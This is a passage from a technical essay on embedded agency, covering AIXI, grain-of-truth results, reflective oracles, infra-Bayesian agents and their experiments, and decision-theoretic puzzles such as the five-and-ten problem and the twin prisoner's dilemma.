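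*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) makes this kind of rewriting the normal case. In the first version of its model, the agent proposes its own next policy at every step, and the environment returns the policy that the agent will have. The model needs no separate exchange of actions and observations, because the environment can read and write anything in the agent's memory. No agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, because for each agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent a reward of 1.

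The second version removes the outside computer that had been running the agent. The environment now computes the agent, which is only a string of bits on the world's tape. If πₜ is that string at step t, the value of a sequence of strings is

V(π₁, …, πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁, …, πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁, …, πₜ) + V(π₁, …, πₜ)], summed over all possible strings πₜ.

Here ρ is the probability that the environment produces the next string, u is the utility function, and γₜ is the weight given to step t. The only thing left to choose is the initial string π₁, which has a maximum length.

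Orseau and Ring suggest picturing the agent as a square of cells in the Game of Life containing a particular pattern, its "heart". Utility is 1 for each step the heart survives and 0 afterwards, and passing gliders can destroy the heart. Suppose a designer can choose between two initial squares. In a fragile square, the heart lasts 40 steps if no glider arrives and 4 if one does, while in a shielded square it lasts 30 steps either way. If the chance of a glider is one half, the heart lasts 22 steps on average in the fragile square, so the designer should choose the shielded one.

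The shielded square need not contain a utility function or a probability for gliders. The designer uses both in a calculation that ends before the square's first step. Orseau and Ring accept that, as a consequence, only the processes that set the initial bits, such as programmers, make a genuine choice. They add that the programmers are part of the environment too.

The boundary may not last either. The heart may drift away from the original square, or the utility function may count live cells across the whole grid. After the first step, πₜ may only describe whichever part of the world the utility function evaluates. Orseau and Ring think their framework allows us to ask "Where is the boundary between the agent and its environment?", but they leave the question open.

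According to Wyeth and Hutter (2025) in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Hutter's AIXI has the opposite limitation, since nothing in its environment can overwrite its policy.

Their doubt seems fair, because Orseau and Ring's formula ranks initial strings but doesn't show whether the best ones have anything in common, such as a memory, beliefs or a stable boundary. Lewandowski and colleagues add a condition on the boundary and derive a policy with memory from it.

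For a real robot with only its sensor as input, that condition holds some of the time. The casing keeps other influences out until somebody opens it. We could describe this with the "assume" operation that removed the meteor, considering only the worlds in which the casing stays closed. In those worlds, the sensor is the robot's whole input and the robot has a policy. In the other worlds, a designer who wants to predict the robot also has to model the technician.

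## Can the agent's hypotheses include the world that contains it?

A designer who predicts a robot from outside can add the technician to the model. The robot can't do this with Bayes' rule, which only moves probability among hypotheses the robot already has. Most guarantees about Bayesian learning therefore assume realizability, the condition that the true world is one of the hypotheses the agent gives positive probability. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth, after a 1993 paper by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer.

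### When every hypothesis is false

The counter that went up on wet days and down on dry ones had only two hypotheses, a wet climate with rain on 75 per cent of days and a dry one with rain on 25 per cent. If wet days outnumber dry days by k, the odds in favour of the wet climate are 3ᵏ to 1.

Suppose it actually rains on 60 per cent of days. After 100 days, there have been about 20 more wet days than dry ones, and the odds are about 3.5 billion to 1 in favour of the hypothesis that the chance of rain is 0.75. The agent is almost certain of this false hypothesis and gives rain a probability of 0.75 every day. If someone offers it a ticket for 70 cents that pays $1 if it rains, the agent buys the ticket and loses 10 cents on average. No bookmaker can make a Dutch book against this agent, because its prices are coherent and it follows Bayes' rule exactly.

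If it rains on half of all days, the agent swings forever between near-certainty that the climate is wet and near-certainty that it is dry. The lead of wet days over dry ones behaves like a gambler's winnings from fair coin tosses. After 100 days the lead is typically about eight in one direction or the other, which gives odds of 6,561 to 1 for the corresponding climate, and with probability 1 it changes sign infinitely often. Demski and Garrabrant list this oscillation among the failures that can occur without realizability, along with badly calibrated probabilities and bad estimates of hidden variables.

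The problem goes away if the agent includes the true hypothesis, even with a low prior probability. Suppose the agent also gives a probability of 0.01 to a climate with rain on half of all days. After 100 days, 50 of them wet, the odds in favour of this third hypothesis are about 18,000 to 1. More generally, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if an agent gives the true environment any positive prior probability, its forecasts of the whole future converge to the true probabilities, with probability 1. Meulemans and colleagues stress that the environment can keep changing, as long as some hypothesis describes how it changes.

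One guarantee still holds when every hypothesis is false. Suppose each forecast scores log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to what happened, so that lower scores are better. An agent's total score is never more than log₂(1/w) bits worse than that of any hypothesis with prior w. The agent with two equally likely climates is therefore never more than one bit worse than the better of them. But when it rains on half of all days, each climate scores about 1.21 bits a day on average, while a constant forecast of one half scores 1. So although the agent does almost as well as its best hypothesis, it falls behind the constant forecast by about 0.21 bits a day on average.

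### Two obstacles for an agent inside the world

The weather agent needed only one more number. An agent needs far more for a detailed hypothesis about its whole world, because the world includes the agent. Even a world consisting only of a robot's m two-state memory cells and one extra cell has 2ᵐ⁺¹ possible states. The robot's memory has only 2ᵐ possible states, so the robot cannot have a different memory for each state of the world.

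A short description can sometimes specify a large world, as the rule and starting pattern do in the Game of Life. Demski and Garrabrant accept that an embedded agent might know the true physics and starting conditions of its universe but be able to work out only rough consequences. But Bayes' rule requires the probability that each hypothesis gives to each observation. If the agent can't calculate that probability, it can't tell how much an observation should raise or lower the probability of the hypothesis.

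The other obstacle is self-reference, which more memory doesn't remove. An agent's prediction can't be accurate if another part of the world always responds by making it false, as policymakers did with the forecast of Covid-19 infections. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road whose builders will look at the map and choose a different route.

### AIXI, the signature without limits

AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal learner, shows how far the Bayesian signature can go if we ignore both obstacles. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing its observations. A universal Turing machine U, an idealised computer that can run any program, takes a program q and a sequence of actions, and outputs a sequence of observations o and rewards r. The weight of a sequence of observations and rewards, given the actions, is

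W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ,

where ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. A 10-bit program has weight 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program has about a millionth, so simple worlds start with more probability than complicated ones. Programs whose output contradicts the history so far drop out of the sum, which has the same effect as Bayes' rule.

At step k, AIXI chooses

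aₖ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · W.

The arg max ranges over the possible present actions, and each max over the possible actions at a later step. Each Σ sums over the observations and rewards that might follow the action before it. The formula therefore averages over what the world might do, on the assumption that AIXI will choose its best action at every later step. The bracket is the total reward from now until the last step, m. We don't need to divide by the probability of the history, because that probability is the same for every action.

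For example, suppose it is the last step and only two programs fit the history. In the 10-bit program, the sprinkler earns a reward of 1 and the hose earns nothing. In the 12-bit program, the sprinkler earns nothing and the hose earns 3. The shorter program has four times the weight, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The expected reward is 0.8 for the sprinkler and 0.6 for the hose, so AIXI chooses the sprinkler.

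In any computable environment, AIXI's forecasts of its observations and rewards converge to the true probabilities. If the shortest program for the environment is 1,000 bits long, the total log score of AIXI's forecasts is at most about 1,000 bits worse than that of a forecaster who knew the environment from the start, however long AIXI runs.

The guarantees for AIXI's actions are much weaker. It earns the highest possible expected reward if the environment is drawn from its own prior, but as Demski and Garrabrant remark, this is nearly the definition of AIXI. In a particular environment it can do badly forever. Its forecasts converge only along the history it actually produces, and it may never try the action that would correct a mistake. Suppose a robot thinks that opening a valve would probably permanently flood its motor. If it is wrong, it never finds out, because it never opens the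 valve. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that Bayesian agents can fail this way even when they have a grain of truth.

Thompson sampling avoids the trap. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, according to its posterior probabilities, follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true, and after a while picks again. An agent that explores like this eventually learns to act optimally, but Meulemans and colleagues point out that it may first disable itself. If the valve does flood the motor, the robot has no decisions left to make, so every policy is trivially optimal.

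No program can compute AIXI's forecasts. If one could, another program could run it and always output whichever of two digits it forecast as less probable. AIXI would then be wrong at every step in a computable environment, which contradicts its guarantee. A computer can approach the weight W from below by running more programs for longer. But it can't calculate how much weight remains to be added, so it can't determine with certainty which of two closely matched actions is better.

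AIXI's hypothesis class contains only environments that a computer can at least approximate from below, so it excludes AIXI itself and any environment that contains a second AIXI. If two AIXIs meet, neither has a "grain of truth", meaning a prior that gives its actual environment positive probability, and the convergence theorem applies to neither. Demski and Garrabrant object that the theory defines rational learning only for an agent much larger than anything it has to learn about.

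### One distribution for actions and percepts

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take its actions as given and predict only its percepts, meaning its observations and rewards. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct way to include the agent in its own model. Their variant, joint AIXI, treats the alternating sequence of actions and percepts as the output of a single program, and plans with the resulting distribution. Its actions then count as evidence about its surroundings, because hypotheses that predicted those actions gain weight.

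This change can prevent it from learning a very simple environment, in which each percept is a copy of the action before it, so that an agent that outputs 1 then sees 1. Ordinary AIXI learns this environment easily. If its prior for "percepts copy actions" is 1/1,000, the probability it gives to the correct sequence of percepts never falls below 1/1,000, however long the sequence gets. But Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct percepts falls to zero.

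A joint hypothesis has to predict the actions as well as the percepts, so one in which percepts copy actions can lose weight by predicting the actions badly, even though it predicts the percepts perfectly. The harmful sequence of actions must be one that no computer can produce. Wyeth and Hutter allow for such sequences because joint AIXI, like AIXI, is not computable, so its own behaviour is outside its hypothesis class. They treat the actions as if an adversary had chosen them.

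The failure depends on leaving the probabilities unnormalised. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Normalising divides each probability by their sum, so 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.75 and 0.25. With this correction, joint AIXI's predictions become accurate in every deterministic environment that produces percepts forever, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

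We also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful sequence, because the proof shows only that such a sequence exists. The result is good evidence that we can't simply transfer AIXI's guarantees to an agent that predicts itself, but it doesn't show that such an agent would fail in practice.

### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Meulemans and colleagues explain why trying to give AIXI a grain of truth by adding the missing agents to its hypotheses is circular. Suppose the first player's best policy is missing from the second player's hypotheses, so we add it. This changes the second player's beliefs and may change its own best policy, which might now be missing from the first player's hypotheses. Adding that policy may in turn change the first player's best policy. A solution has to be a set of policies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about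 the set.

Leike and colleagues describe a small set of policies that contains the best reply to any mixture of its members. In each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more in that round by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some particular round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best reply is to cooperate until the other player seems close enough to defecting, and then to defect forever. This policy is itself in the set that each player considers possible, so both players have a grain of truth. But if we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the best reply is no longer in the set.

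Until recently, only small sets like this were known to work. The first large one used a reflective oracle, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions that no ordinary program can. An oracle can usually answer questions only about ordinary programs, but a reflective oracle can also answer questions about programs that consult it.

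A query to the oracle consists of a machine T, an input x and a number p. T may itself query the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p, and no if the probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle avoids contradictions by answering at random in some cases. Consider a machine that asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the machine would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the machine outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half. The oracle is allowed to answer at random at that value, so there is no contradiction.

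Some machines may run forever. For example, a machine might output 1 with probability 0.5, output 0 with probability 0.2 and never stop with probability 0.3. The oracle divides that 0.3 between the two outputs so that their probabilities add up to 1. It may therefore treat the probability of outputting 1 as any fixed number from 0.5 to 0.8.

An agent can use the oracle to measure any probability by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. If the answer is yes at 0.5, no at 0.75 and yes at 0.625, the probability lies between 0.625 and 0.75, and ten questions narrow it to within about 0.001. The agent can also compare two actions. Suppose their expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.7 and 0.4. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability (1 + 0.7 − 0.4) / 2, or 0.65, and asks whether this probability is greater than 0.5. The oracle answers yes if the first action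 is better and no if the second is better. If they are equally good, it may answer at random, but either choice is then optimal.

If the agent's hypotheses are all the machines that can consult the oracle, they include the agent itself, because it uses the oracle to form its predictions and choose its actions. An environment that contains another agent of the same kind is also one of these machines and has a positive prior probability. Both agents query the oracle, whose answers are already consistent with what both will do, so neither has to simulate the other in full. Full simulation would never end if each simulation contained the other.

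No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of approximations that converges to it. Their program lists all the questions. At stage k, it looks for answers to the first k questions that are consistent when it runs each machine for k steps, and it makes the answers more precise as k grows. Nobody can tell at any given stage how close the answers are to the oracle's.

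Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) extend and correct this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They acknowledge that the 2016 paper, which Leike and Taylor also co-wrote, did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem because it concentrated on Thompson sampling. Their set of strategies contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for a Bayesian whose beliefs cover the set.

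Wyeth and colleagues also use the reflective oracle to complete Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI has one distribution over environments and another over policies that it might be following, and it uses the second to predict its own future actions. Catt and colleagues had to assume that Self-AIXI's true policy was among those it considered. The oracle lets Wyeth and colleagues construct a set of policies that contains the true one.

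### Beliefs about universes

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about everything else. It updates the first only on its actions and the second only on its percepts. The embedded Bayesian agents of Meulemans and colleagues have a single distribution over universes. A universe λ gives a probability to every sequence of actions and percepts, so it describes the agent's behaviour and its surroundings together. If h is the history so far, the agent updates once after its action a and again after the percept e:

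w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

w(λ | h, a, e) = w(λ | h, a) · λ(e | h, a) / ρ(e | h, a).

Here w is the probability of a universe, and ρ is the agent's overall prediction, averaged over universes by their current probabilities.

Suppose a lawn robot knows that it and the robot next door run the same program, but doesn't know which program. It considers two universes equally likely. In one, each robot waters at dawn with probability 0.9, and in the other, with probability 0.1. The robot therefore gives its neighbour a 0.5 probability of watering at dawn. It then waters at dawn itself. The first universe now has probability 0.9, and the robot's forecast for its neighbour rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, before it has seen the neighbour do anything. Self-AIXI would learn only about itself from this action, so its forecast for the neighbour would stay at 0.5.

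The convergence theorem still holds when the agent is part of the universe it predicts. If the agent gives positive probability to the true universe, its forecasts of both its own actions and its percepts become accurate. But the true universe now depends on the agent's prior, because changing the prior may change the agent's actions and so make a different universe the true one. A designer therefore can't first find out what the true universe is and then choose a prior that includes it, as one could for an agent outside its environment.

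Meulemans and colleagues solve this problem for a universal version of the agent, whose hypotheses include all computable universes and whose prior favours simple ones. In one of their two constructions, the universes are machines that can consult a reflective oracle. By the same reasoning as before, an agent that plans with this oracle is itself such a machine, and so is any universe made up of several of these agents and a computable environment. The agent's hypotheses therefore include the true universe.

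The other construction uses a new kind of oracle that answers questions only about the agent's own predictive distribution, such as whether it assigns the next digit a probability greater than p. This distribution averages over universes whose inhabitants can consult the same oracle, so the definition is circular. The main result is a proof that a consistent solution exists. Meulemans and colleagues call the resulting distribution a reflective universal inductor.

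| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What it answers questions about | Any machine that can consult it | Its own predictions |
| Programs that never stop | It assigns their missing probability arbitrarily | They add nothing to the prediction |
| Priors | Different agents can have different ones | All agents share one |
| Questions allowed for each action | No limit | A limited number |
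| Planning | Exact, over an infinite future | Approximate, over a limited number of steps |

As with AIXI, accurate forecasts don't guarantee good actions. Meulemans and colleagues construct a case in which an agent that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead never learns to act optimally, even though it has a grain of truth. The case also applies to Self-AIXI, so it refutes a conjecture by Catt and colleagues. How agents that predict themselves should choose actions is a separate problem.

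Both constructions improve on AIXI by removing the obstacle of self-reference, but the obstacle of size remains. No computer can run these agents exactly. Each agent has to weigh infinitely many universes, and even the limit-computable version of the reflective oracle gives only approximations of unknown accuracy. Wyeth and Hutter call the need for unlimited computation the main, serious limitation of AIXI with a reflective oracle. Such an agent can include itself among its hypotheses because the theory gives every inhabitant of its universe access to the same uncomputable oracle.

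Meulemans and colleagues describe neural networks trained to predict both actions and observations as a practical counterpart. Such a network always returns a prediction without simulating an endless chain of agents that predict each other. But they consider training one to reliably approximate Bayesian prediction from a prior that favours simplicity an open problem, so we can't yet use the convergence theorem to predict what such a network will learn.

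### Hypotheses that leave things out

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, relaxes the requirement that one of the agent's hypotheses be exactly true by allowing hypotheses to be incomplete. For example, a hypothesis might be that the chance of rain is always between 0.4 and 0.8, with no further claim about how it varies. This hypothesis is true of many worlds that the agent could never describe in full, including worlds in which the weather depends on the agent.

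*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) defines an imprecise belief Ψ as a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members. The expected value of a payoff f is the worst that any member allows:

E_Ψ[f] = min E_μ[f], taken over all distributions μ in Ψ.

The agent chooses the policy for which this worst case is best. With the belief about rain above, it would pay up to 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. It would pay up to 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry, because the chance of a dry day might be as low as 0.2. The two prices add up to only 60 cents, but a bookmaker can't exploit the gap as de Finetti's could, because the agent would only buy at these prices. It would not sell the rain ticket for less than 80 cents.

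The learning guarantee is weaker than convergence to the truth, but it doesn't require any hypothesis to describe the world fully. Regret is how much less reward an agent gets than it would with the best policy. If an algorithm has low regret for every hypothesis in its class, its average reward will be at least about as high as the best guarantee from any true hypothesis. For example, if one true hypothesis guarantees an average reward of 0.4 and a narrower true hypothesis guarantees 0.6, the agent will eventually average at least about 0.6. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves a bound of this kind for repeated choices among a set of actions. The bound on total regret over N rounds grows roughly as √N, so the bound on average regret per round falls to about a tenth when there are a hundred times as many rounds.

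At least one of the agent's hypotheses still has to be true, but it can be vague. The hypothesis "anything might happen" is true of every world, but it guarantees nothing. The agent gains from this approach only if it has a hypothesis that is true and still narrow enough to support a useful guarantee.

An agent that chooses by the worst case also needs a new update rule. Suppose it considers two distributions, A and B, both of which give a probability of one half that the barometer falls. If the barometer doesn't fall, the agent receives $10 under A and nothing under B. If it falls, the agent gets a ticket it has chosen. Ticket X is worth nothing under A and $6 under B, and ticket Y is worth $4 under both.

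| | Value under A | Value under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, before the reading | $5 | $3 | $3 |
| Y, before the reading | $7 | $2 | $2 |
| X, after a fall, ignoring the other branch | $0 | $6 | $0 |
| Y, after a fall, ignoring the other branch | $4 | $4 | $4 |

Before the reading, the agent plans to choose X. If it simply applied Bayes' rule to each distribution after a fall, it would switch to Y. Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by remembering what each distribution implied about the branch that didn't happen. It replaces a distribution μ with a pair (λμ, b), which gives a payoff f the value

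λ · E_μ[f] + b.

After a fall, λ is 0.5 for both distributions, and b is $5 for A and zero for B. The values are then the same as before the reading, so the agent keeps to its plan. If a belief contains only one distribution, b adds the same amount to every option, so it doesn't change which option is best, and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

### Worst-case agents in experiments

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. They tested it on simple repeated choices in which actions don't change the state of the world. As a check, they gave it a belief with a single member, and it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent in four environments.

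Their next test has two levers, each of which pays 1 or nothing. The first lever's chance of paying can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and the second's from 0.4 to 0.8. Both chances may change at every step, even in response to the agent. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second lever, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. On average, it gets at most 0.3 less per step than the better lever would pay, while an agent that always pulled the first could get 0.5 less.

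Each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of one extreme combination of chances, and under some of these combinations the first lever is better. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second lever. The test therefore shows that the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need a prior over the chances, not that every Bayesian would do worse. The infra-Bayesian agent also keeps choosing the second lever however often the first one pays out, because past results might be meant to mislead it.

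Another test used a world that depends on the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor guesses whether an agent will take only a closed box or both that box and an open one, and the agent then chooses. Here the open box held $1, and the closed box held $10 only if the predictor had guessed that the agent would leave the open one. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so the two are equal when α is 0.55. The agent took one box when α was higher than this and both when it was lower, which maximised its average earnings. The test did not require learning, because the agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

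The last test measured how much reward an agent gives up by being cautious. One lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world nothing else happens, but in a risky world the better lever sometimes brings a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent didn't assign a probability to the world being risky and prepared for the worse case. The Bayesian agents started with either the correct probability or a badly wrong one. The greedy agents always chose the lever with the higher expected reward, while the others used Thompson sampling.

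| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
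| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When nearly all worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian with the correct prior, and far better than the Bayesians with the wrong prior. When nearly all worlds were safe, its median regret was 39.6, which is 99 times that of the greedy Bayesian. An agent would lose that much by pulling the worse lever 99 times, so the infra-Bayesian agent seems to have avoided the better lever almost throughout.

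Even the Bayesian agents with the wrong prior gave risky worlds a probability of 0.01, so the truth was among their hypotheses. They did badly because they discovered it too late and lost a great deal in doing so. The test is therefore evidence about mistaken priors more than about missing hypotheses. The test with the two changing levers comes closer to the problem of an embedded agent, because every hypothesis with fixed chances may be false there, but the agent in that test learned nothing. Aryal and colleagues also report that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time, and that they have not yet extended the agent to large sets of hypotheses or to decisions with several steps.

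## How can an agent choose when its action is itself a fact about the world?

The self-predicting agents of Meulemans and colleagues become accurate at predicting their own actions, which makes it harder for them to choose. Arg max, like any operation of the form (A → O) → A, requires a function that maps every available action to its outcome. An agent inside the world has no such function, because in that world it takes only one of the available actions.

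Suppose a lawn robot is certain that it will use the sprinkler and not the hose. To find how likely the hose would be to wet the lawn, it conditions on using the hose:

P(wet | hose) = P(wet and hose) / P(hose) = 0 / 0.

The result is undefined, so the robot can't calculate an expected utility for the hose or compare it with the sprinkler. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory has the same problem, because it assigns no desirability to an event with probability zero.

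Logical omniscience makes it hard for a Bayesian agent to avoid being certain about its own action. The agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so if it knows its own program and inputs, it already knows what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent without logical omniscience may also work out its action before it acts.

### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant show how badly this can go with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. The whole situation consists of two short programs, each of which can refer to the other's code. The universe's program, U, outputs 10 if the agent's program outputs 10, and 5 if it outputs 5. The agent's program, A, spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

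(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y),

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though we would expect this search to fail because $5 leads to 5 and $10 leads to 10.

The reason lies partly in the arrow. In logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false. So if the agent doesn't take the $10, the sentence "if the agent takes the $10, the universe outputs 0" is true. The other ingredient is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a system can prove that if a sentence P is provable, then P is true. According to Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P itself. With □X for "X is provable", this is

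□(□P → P) → □P.

Let P be the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0, so that taking the $10 supposedly yields nothing. The argument is as follows.

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent eventually finds the proof and, because 5 is greater than 0, takes the $5.
3. The universe then outputs 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent has not taken the $10, so the second half of P is true as well.
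5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this by examining the two programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The reasoning contains no logical mistake. P is true, but only because the agent takes the $5, and the agent takes the $5 because it has proved P. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Searching longer doesn't help, since it only makes the agent more certain to find such a proof.

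A spurious proof can mislead an agent even if its program doesn't treat the two actions differently, as this one does by taking the $10 by default and needing a proof only to take the $5. We could instead have the agent look for any proof of what both actions lead to, shortest proofs first, and take the better action. It would then choose correctly here, because the proof of the true values is very short. But if we replace the universe's program with one that always gives the same output and is much harder to predict, the proof of the true values gets longer. The spurious proof stays short because it bypasses the complicated part, so the agent may find it first.

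People have no trouble taking the $10. Someone who is sure to take it may believe something absurd about taking the $5, such as that it would mean they had gone blind, but this does no harm because the $5 is the worse option. The formal agent's absurd prediction is about the $10, so it never takes the $10 and nothing corrects the mistake.

### Ways to keep both actions possible

The simplest repair is to ensure the agent is never completely certain of its action. Meulemans and colleagues require what they call a grain of uncertainty, meaning that the agent's overall prediction gives every finite history a positive probability, whatever actions it contains. A prior that includes a completely random universe meets this condition.

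Conditioning no longer requires dividing by zero, but it may still give a poor answer. Suppose the lawn robot gives probability 0.99 to a universe in which it certainly uses the sprinkler, and 0.01 to one in which a coin decides everything, including what it does and whether the lawn gets wet. If it conditions on using the hose, only the random universe remains. It then concludes that the hose would wet the lawn with probability one half, even if the hose works perfectly.

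Demski and Garrabrant give a more troubling case, to which we add numbers. A robot can reach its charger by a left path, with a utility of 5, or a shorter right path, with a utility of 10. It believes that it always goes left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits, in which case it goes right and drives into a pond, with a utility of −100. Conditional on going right, it expects −100, so it goes left every time, and its belief about when it goes right stays true. Yet if the undamaged robot went right, it would get 10.

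An agent can get evidence about the option it neglects by occasionally acting at random. Under a rule called epsilon-exploration, the agent takes each action with at least some small probability. If it meets similar problems often enough, it can learn what both bills are worth. An agent that picks a bill at random in 2 per cent of rounds takes the wrong one in 1 per cent, which costs it 5 cents a round on average. The loss is much larger if one of the random acts floods its motor.

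An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from its random acts, because they show only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer might not predict a theft that happens only as a rare random act, or might not think a single anomaly worth punishing. The applicant could then learn that stealing is worthwhile, even though an applicant with a policy of stealing would never be hired.

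*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem with self-driving cars. Suppose a car decides at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both, and the experiment may favour careful driving. Once people know that thousands of these cars drive carefully, they cut them off, and the journeys take longer. Drivers have already done this to cautious self-driving cars.

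Another repair keeps the agent from knowing its choice until it finishes deliberating. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that an agent takes a different action if it becomes too sure of the one it will take. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent would take the $10 if it ever proved that it wouldn't. If its proof system is sound, it can't find such a proof, because taking the $10 would make the conclusion false. The agent therefore never has to act on the rule, but the rule still blocks the spurious argument, which depends on proving that the agent doesn't take the $10.

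One rule requires an agent to take any action it proves it won't take. If the rule uses probabilities instead of proofs, a robot that becomes 99.9 per cent sure it won't drive into a pond may have to drive into it. The rule also forbids the agent to use some of what it could know about itself, and it can't stop someone else from predicting the agent's action and announcing the prediction.

The last repair treats an act as an intervention, something set from outside that changes nothing except its effects. Causal theorists write this as do(a). In the five-and-ten problem, we replace the agent's output in the universe's program with 10, and the universe then outputs 10. In the case of the two paths, setting the robot's action to "right" doesn't damage its circuits, so the right path is worth almost exactly 10.

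This gives sensible answers in both cases, but someone has to decide what to cross out. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a person who writes down a decision problem has already divided the world into an agent and the rest, with a hole where the agent goes, and they consider this most of the work. An agent inside the world can't simply observe where the hole is. This is especially difficult if the agent's program appears in the universe twice.

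### A twin in the world

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays a single round against a copy of itself, and neither can see the other's move. The table shows what the agent receives.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the twin matches the agent's choice with probability q. An exact copy with the same inputs has a q of 1, while a similar program might have a q of 0.8. If the agent conditions on each act, its expected utilities are

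EU(cooperate) = 3q + 0 · (1 − q) = 3q

EU(defect) = 1 · q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q.

Cooperating is better when 3q > 5 − 4q, or when q is greater than 5/7 (about 0.71). At a q of 0.8, the agent expects 2.4 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting. Evidential decision theory is the view that an agent should evaluate acts by conditioning on them. An agent that follows it chooses the act it would most prefer to learn it had chosen.

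Causal decision theory instead evaluates acts as interventions. The agent's move has no effect on its twin's, so the twin cooperates with some probability p whatever the agent does. This gives

EU(do(cooperate)) = 3p

EU(do(defect)) = 5p + 1 · (1 − p) = 1 + 4p.

Defecting is better by 1 + p, which is positive for every p. The calculation does not use q, so a causal agent defects even against an exact copy.

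The best argument for conditioning is that the twins, who are exact copies, get 3 each if they both condition but 1 each if they both reason causally. The causal reasoners can predict this before they start. A designer who had to install the same program in both twins would choose one that conditions.

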